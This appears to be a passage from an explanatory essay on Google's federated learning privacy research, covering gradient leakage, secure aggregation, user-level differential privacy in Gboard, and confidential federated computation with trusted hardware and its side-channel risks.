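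Google strongly influenced the research agenda for federated learning on phones. It had much less influence on work between institutions, where other companies built most of the software and hospitals brought their own research problems. Even for phones, the agenda reflected real constraints, and academics unaware of them might have spent years on methods that no phone could run.

The reliance on simulation is a more serious weakness. The 2019 paper encouraged researchers to create new test cases by splitting existing public datasets into clients. Many did something similar, though not necessarily because of the paper. For example, most of the cancer imaging studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed were simulations. Hospitals can fix this themselves by forming a network, but for phones, the companies that run the services control access to the devices. An academic could show that a new method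 beat federated averaging on Stack Overflow posts, but needed a company's cooperation to test it on millions of phones.

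## How did this work change privacy research, and where did it fall short?

To test whether keeping data on a phone protects that data, researchers needed only a model and the update that a client would send back, not access to millions of phones. Ramage and his colleagues had already described the weakness in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), which explained how an update can reveal the words a person has typed.

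A typical keyboard model has some parameters that each belong to a single word, and training changes them only if that word appears in the training text. If someone has recently typed "biopsy", the update from their phone will have nonzero entries for that word's parameters. Those entries will be zero if the owner never typed it. Anyone who can read the update can therefore list the words typed on that phone by looking for the nonzero entries.

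### What an attacker can recover

Later research on gradient leakage showed that attackers could recover more than lists of words. The attacker starts with a randomly generated training example, computes the update it would produce, and keeps adjusting the example until that update matches the client's real one. This can recover images or text almost exactly if the client trained on only a few examples. It becomes harder as the client uses more data or takes more training steps before sending its update. The attacker must know the model, which the server does, and must see one client's update separately from the others.

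In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2023), Franziska Boenisch and colleagues considered a dishonest server that alters the model before sending it out, so that the updates it receives contain copies of individual training examples. This attack is more powerful, but it requires the server to tamper with the training.

Mohamed Suliman and Douglas Leith studied the kind of next-word model that Gboard uses. They recovered a user's typed words with high accuracy, and much of the word order, even when the client trained on batches of examples or added some noise of its own. They too assumed that the server could read each client's update separately. Their result shows what a server could do with such an update, but it is not evidence that Google did it.

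### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the total of the updates, so Ramage and eight co-authors designed a protocol that hides everything else. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2017) presents the full version and lists the nine authors alphabetically.

Suppose that two phones hold the updates 5 and 7 and secretly agree on a mask, the number 20. The first phone adds 20 to its update and the second subtracts it. The server receives 25 and −13, which add up to 12, the correct sum. So that neither number reveals anything on its own, the phones pick the mask at random from the whole range of possible values and let the arithmetic wrap around, as on a clock. On a clock with 100 positions, −13 becomes 87, and 25 + 87 = 112 wraps around to 12. With more phones, every pair agrees on its own mask.

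Masks that cancel out were not new, and Bonawitz and colleagues described their protocol as quite similar to earlier work by Ács and Castelluccia. The protocol's main achievement was to make the idea practical for phones. An update may contain millions of numbers, so exchanging a full-length mask with every other phone would take far too much data. Instead, each pair of phones agrees on a short secret, and both use it to generate the same long list of random-looking numbers.

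Dropouts are a harder problem. If the second phone loses its connection before it sends −13, the server is left with 25 and a mask it cannot remove. To prepare for this, each phone splits the secret that generates its masks into pieces and gives one to every other phone. Any large enough group of phones can rebuild the secret from its pieces, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. When a phone drops out, the server collects pieces from the others and removes the leftover masks.

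But the missing phone may only be slow. If its −13 arrives after the server has rebuilt the mask, the server can add 20 and read the 7. To prevent this, every phone adds a second, private mask and splits up the secret behind that one too. For each phone, the other phones reveal either the shared masks, if it dropped out, or the private mask, if it reported, but never both. A late update therefore stays hidden behind its private mask.

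With 1,024 users and about a million 16-bit numbers in each update, a phone had to transfer 1.73 times as much data as it would have without protection. With 16,384 users and about 17 million numbers, the factor was 1.98. Computation grew faster, since each phone's work rises with the square of the number of users.

Other researchers built on the protocol, which became known as SecAgg, and worked on its shortcomings. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) calls it "pioneering work" and credits it with combining pairwise masks and secret sharing. *LightSecAgg* (2021), by another group, identified rebuilding masks as a major bottleneck with many users and proposed a lighter design. Bell, Bonawitz and others, but not Ramage, redesigned the protocol in 2020. Their version could handle thousands of clients per round, and Google used it for Gboard's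 language models, according to Daly and colleagues. Researchers are still working on the dropout problem. In October 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* presented another scheme for recovering the sum when users drop out.

Secure aggregation does not stop the sum from revealing private information. The server still learns that at least one person in the group typed a given word, and if the word is someone's password, that may be enough to compromise it. In a Sybil attack, a dishonest server fills a round with fake clients whose updates are all zero, so that the sum equals the one real person's update. The 2017 protocol relied on a registry of client identities to prevent this.

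### Differential privacy for a whole person

The second remedy limits what the result can reveal. McMahan, Ramage, Kunal Talwar and Li Zhang published it in 2018 as *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, again with the authors in alphabetical order. They adapted federated averaging to protect everything one user contributes. Protecting each sentence separately would be weaker because someone may type the same address hundreds of times.

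Their method adds two steps to a training round. The first, clipping, limits the size of each client's update. An update of 3 and 4 has length 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²). If the limit is 1, clipping shrinks it to 0.6 and 0.8, which keeps its direction. The server then averages the clipped updates. With 1,000 clients and equal weights, adding one client's update to the total can move the average by at most 0.001. In the second step, the server adds random noise, scaled to that maximum, to make it hard to tell from the result whether a particular person took part.

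Differential privacy states the protection as an inequality. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results, the training procedure M must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If epsilon (ε) is 1, one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance, delta (δ). If epsilon is 10, the factor is about 22,000. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker may learn far less.

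Daly and colleagues reported that Google later trained and launched more than thirty Gboard language models with epsilon between 0.994 and 13.69 and delta of 10⁻¹⁰. The lower end is a strong guarantee. At the upper end, the factor e^epsilon is about 880,000, so the formal limit on its own provides very little protection.

All of these figures hold only if Google's server adds the noise as promised. Having the phones add it would remove this reliance on the server. Google tried that for a model that helps Android users select text, but the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee. The best methods need either randomly chosen participants, which is difficult when phones come and go, or noise that depends on what was added in earlier rounds. A central server can keep track of that noise much more easily than a changing group of phones. Users therefore had a mathematical guarantee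 about the finished model but could not check that Google had added the noise it depended on.

### A new definition

By 2021 the group was describing privacy as a set of separate requirements. Daly and colleagues list four principles, which they trace to an article that year by Bonawitz, Kairouz, McMahan and Ramage:

- Users can see and control which of their data a system uses, and for what purpose.
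- Everyone involved, including the service provider, gets as little information as possible.
- Released results reveal nothing unique to one person.
- Users or outside auditors can verify these claims.

Federated learning as Google first ran it did well on only one privacy principle, data minimization. Secure aggregation strengthened data minimization further, and differential privacy addressed anonymization, but outsiders could verify almost nothing about what happened on the server.

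Their 2024 paper, which Zheng Xu and Kairouz led and Ramage co-wrote, therefore changed the definition of federated learning. The 2019 definition required raw data to stay with each client, while the new one requires that clients keep "full control over their data", including which programs may use the data and how well the results must hide individuals. Under this definition, a phone can upload its data and still take part in federated learning, provided the system enforces the owner's conditions.

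The change also solved an engineering problem, because in practice phones could train models of only about 10 to 20 million parameters, while large language models have billions. A skeptic could say the new definition keeps a reassuring name for something quite different. Daly and colleagues partly anticipated this complaint by writing that the name had never been enough to describe a system's privacy, and that each system needs a more detailed account.

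### Confidential federated computation

The design meant to satisfy the new definition came slightly earlier. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposed processing uploaded data inside trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they run and, in principle, hide the data even from the machine's operator. Ramage's role is unusually clear. According to a note on the first page, he and Hubert Eichner "conceived, coordinated, and edited this work", and he is the contact for questions.

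In its current form, the system works as follows:

1. A key service starts up in a protected area. It creates a public key, which phones use to encrypt data, and a private key, which it keeps to itself.
2. The phone downloads the public key, the processor's proof of which program created it, and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the data, their order, how often they may run and the privacy parameters they must use.
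3. The phone checks the proof, and checks that the key service's program and the policy both appear in a public log. It uploads nothing if a check fails.
4. The phone encrypts its data, attaches the policy so that nobody can swap it later, and uploads both.
5. A processing program in another protected area asks for the decryption key. The key service hands it over only if the program and its settings match the policy, and it records the use.
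6. The program computes the statistics, adds noise and releases the result. Any intermediate result leaves the protected area only in encrypted form.

The record of uses matters because without it an operator could run the same analysis many times and average away the noise, or run it once with a person's data and once without and compare the results. The key service keeps the record alongside the private keys, so restarting the system to erase the record would also destroy the keys needed to read the data. Fake clients also help an attacker much less than in plain secure aggregation, because the program adds enough noise to protect a person even if everyone else in the group is fake.

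### New words and voice recordings

Google first used the design for federated analytics, which Ramage and Stefano Mazzocchi had introduced in 2020. Google needs to add new words to Gboard as they become popular, in more than 900 languages, without learning anyone's private ones. Phones upload words missing from their dictionaries, and the program releases only those whose noisy counts pass a threshold. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) reported in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that this method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The previous method took weeks and often failed in languages with few users.

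The new system had an epsilon of ln(3), or about 1.1, for each device per week. The earlier one had an epsilon of 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. The new guarantee is much stronger, but it depends on the server's hardware. The earlier one did not, because the phone added the noise before sending anything.

The second use involved Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones that transcribes speech. Its developers wanted to know whether people were recording meetings, reminders or something else. Transcripts from some of the users who had turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone" went to a protected area, where Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, sorted them by topic, and only noisy totals left that area. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports a user-level epsilon of 1.

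However, the accompanying white paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), explains that the system currently protects each upload separately. If a phone uploads several times during the period in question, the privacy guarantee is weaker for its owner than for each upload. Developers who want to protect a whole user must schedule uploads accordingly.

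Developers can change the question they ask the language model without publishing the new question. The model processes one upload at a time and then resets, so even a question aimed at one person affects only that person's contribution to the noisy totals.

Scale is still limited. In June 2026, Tandon reported in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that Google's production workloads ran only on ordinary processors, with the same 4-billion-parameter model and up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch. Speed and memory remained a significant obstacle to using models with more than 20 billion parameters, which Tandon hoped to overcome with specialized AI chips that offer similar protection.

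### The data now leave the phone

Federated learning became popular on the promise that raw data would stay on users' devices, but the Recorder transcripts leave the phone. Eichner and colleagues replied to this objection for ordinary federated learning, where phones would still do the training and upload no more than before. The server would store encrypted updates for a while instead of combining them immediately in memory, which in their view does not meaningfully increase the risk. For designs that upload raw data, Daly and colleagues argued that the service provider still never sees any individual's information, because encryption and protected hardware now provide the protection that used to come from keeping data on the phone.

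Their reply holds as long as the hardware works. If the hardware fails, the consequences are worse than before, because an attacker gets whole transcripts instead of model updates. The system also cannot prove that it deletes data on time. The key service destroys its keys after a set period, but it has no trustworthy clock, so a dishonest operator could give it an old time to keep the data readable for longer. Users also cannot delete data they have already uploaded, a feature Eichner and colleagues left for future work.

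### Trust in chip makers and code reviewers

Users who no longer have to trust Google's server must instead trust AMD or Intel to have built the processor correctly. Eichner and colleagues answered that this divides the trust, because privacy should fail only if the hardware has a flaw and someone running the system exploits it. Their argument requires the chip maker and the service provider to be independent, and Cheu and colleagues explicitly assume that the two do not collude.

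The system also depends on somebody reading the code. Google publishes the programs that matter for privacy, along with instructions for rebuilding them, and an independent nonprofit runs the public log, so anyone can find out which programs could process a phone's data. But the log only makes a bad policy visible, and a phone would still accept a harmful policy if Google had approved and published it. Phones could require a second signature from an independent auditor, but Eichner and colleagues wrote in their 2025 revision that the production system did not yet do this. The software that runs the checks on the phone is harder to verify than the server software, because few phones have suitable protected hardware and some of the apps are proprietary.

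The most serious risk that the designers admit is side channels, which are clues a program gives off while running, such as its running time, the parts of memory it uses and the length of its messages. On the AMD processors Google uses, the same content at the same memory address always looks the same when encrypted, so someone watching the memory can tell whether a value has changed. An attacker could read the data after learning the keys, or subtract the noise from the results after learning what it was. Eichner and colleagues had built no specific defenses against side channels into their programs, and they did not design the system to withstand physical attacks on the machines or flaws in the processors. In October 2025, Cheu and colleagues still listed side channels as unsolved. The data center's operator is in the best position to exploit them, and if Google runs the machines itself,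 that operator is the company users were no longer supposed to have to trust.

Google's next step was to bring cryptography back. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) wrote in May that they expected researchers to find new side channels, so data should stay safe even when the hardware fails. In their design, each phone encrypts its numbers and sends them in a single message, whereas the older protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds. The server adds up the messages while they are still encrypted. Small groups of phones hold the hints needed to decrypt the total, with noise added, but these hints don't reveal any one phone's contribution. All of this runs inside protected hardware, which proves that the server is following the published protocol. An attacker who breaks into the hardware finds only encrypted contributions.

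Gascón and Raykova thank Ramage and seven others for their leadership, though he is not an author. The method's first application is SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content, whose developers want to measure how accurately it detects that content. So far the method computes only totals. The language model that sorts Recorder transcripts must still run on unencrypted text inside the processor, so the transcripts' privacy still depends on the hardware.
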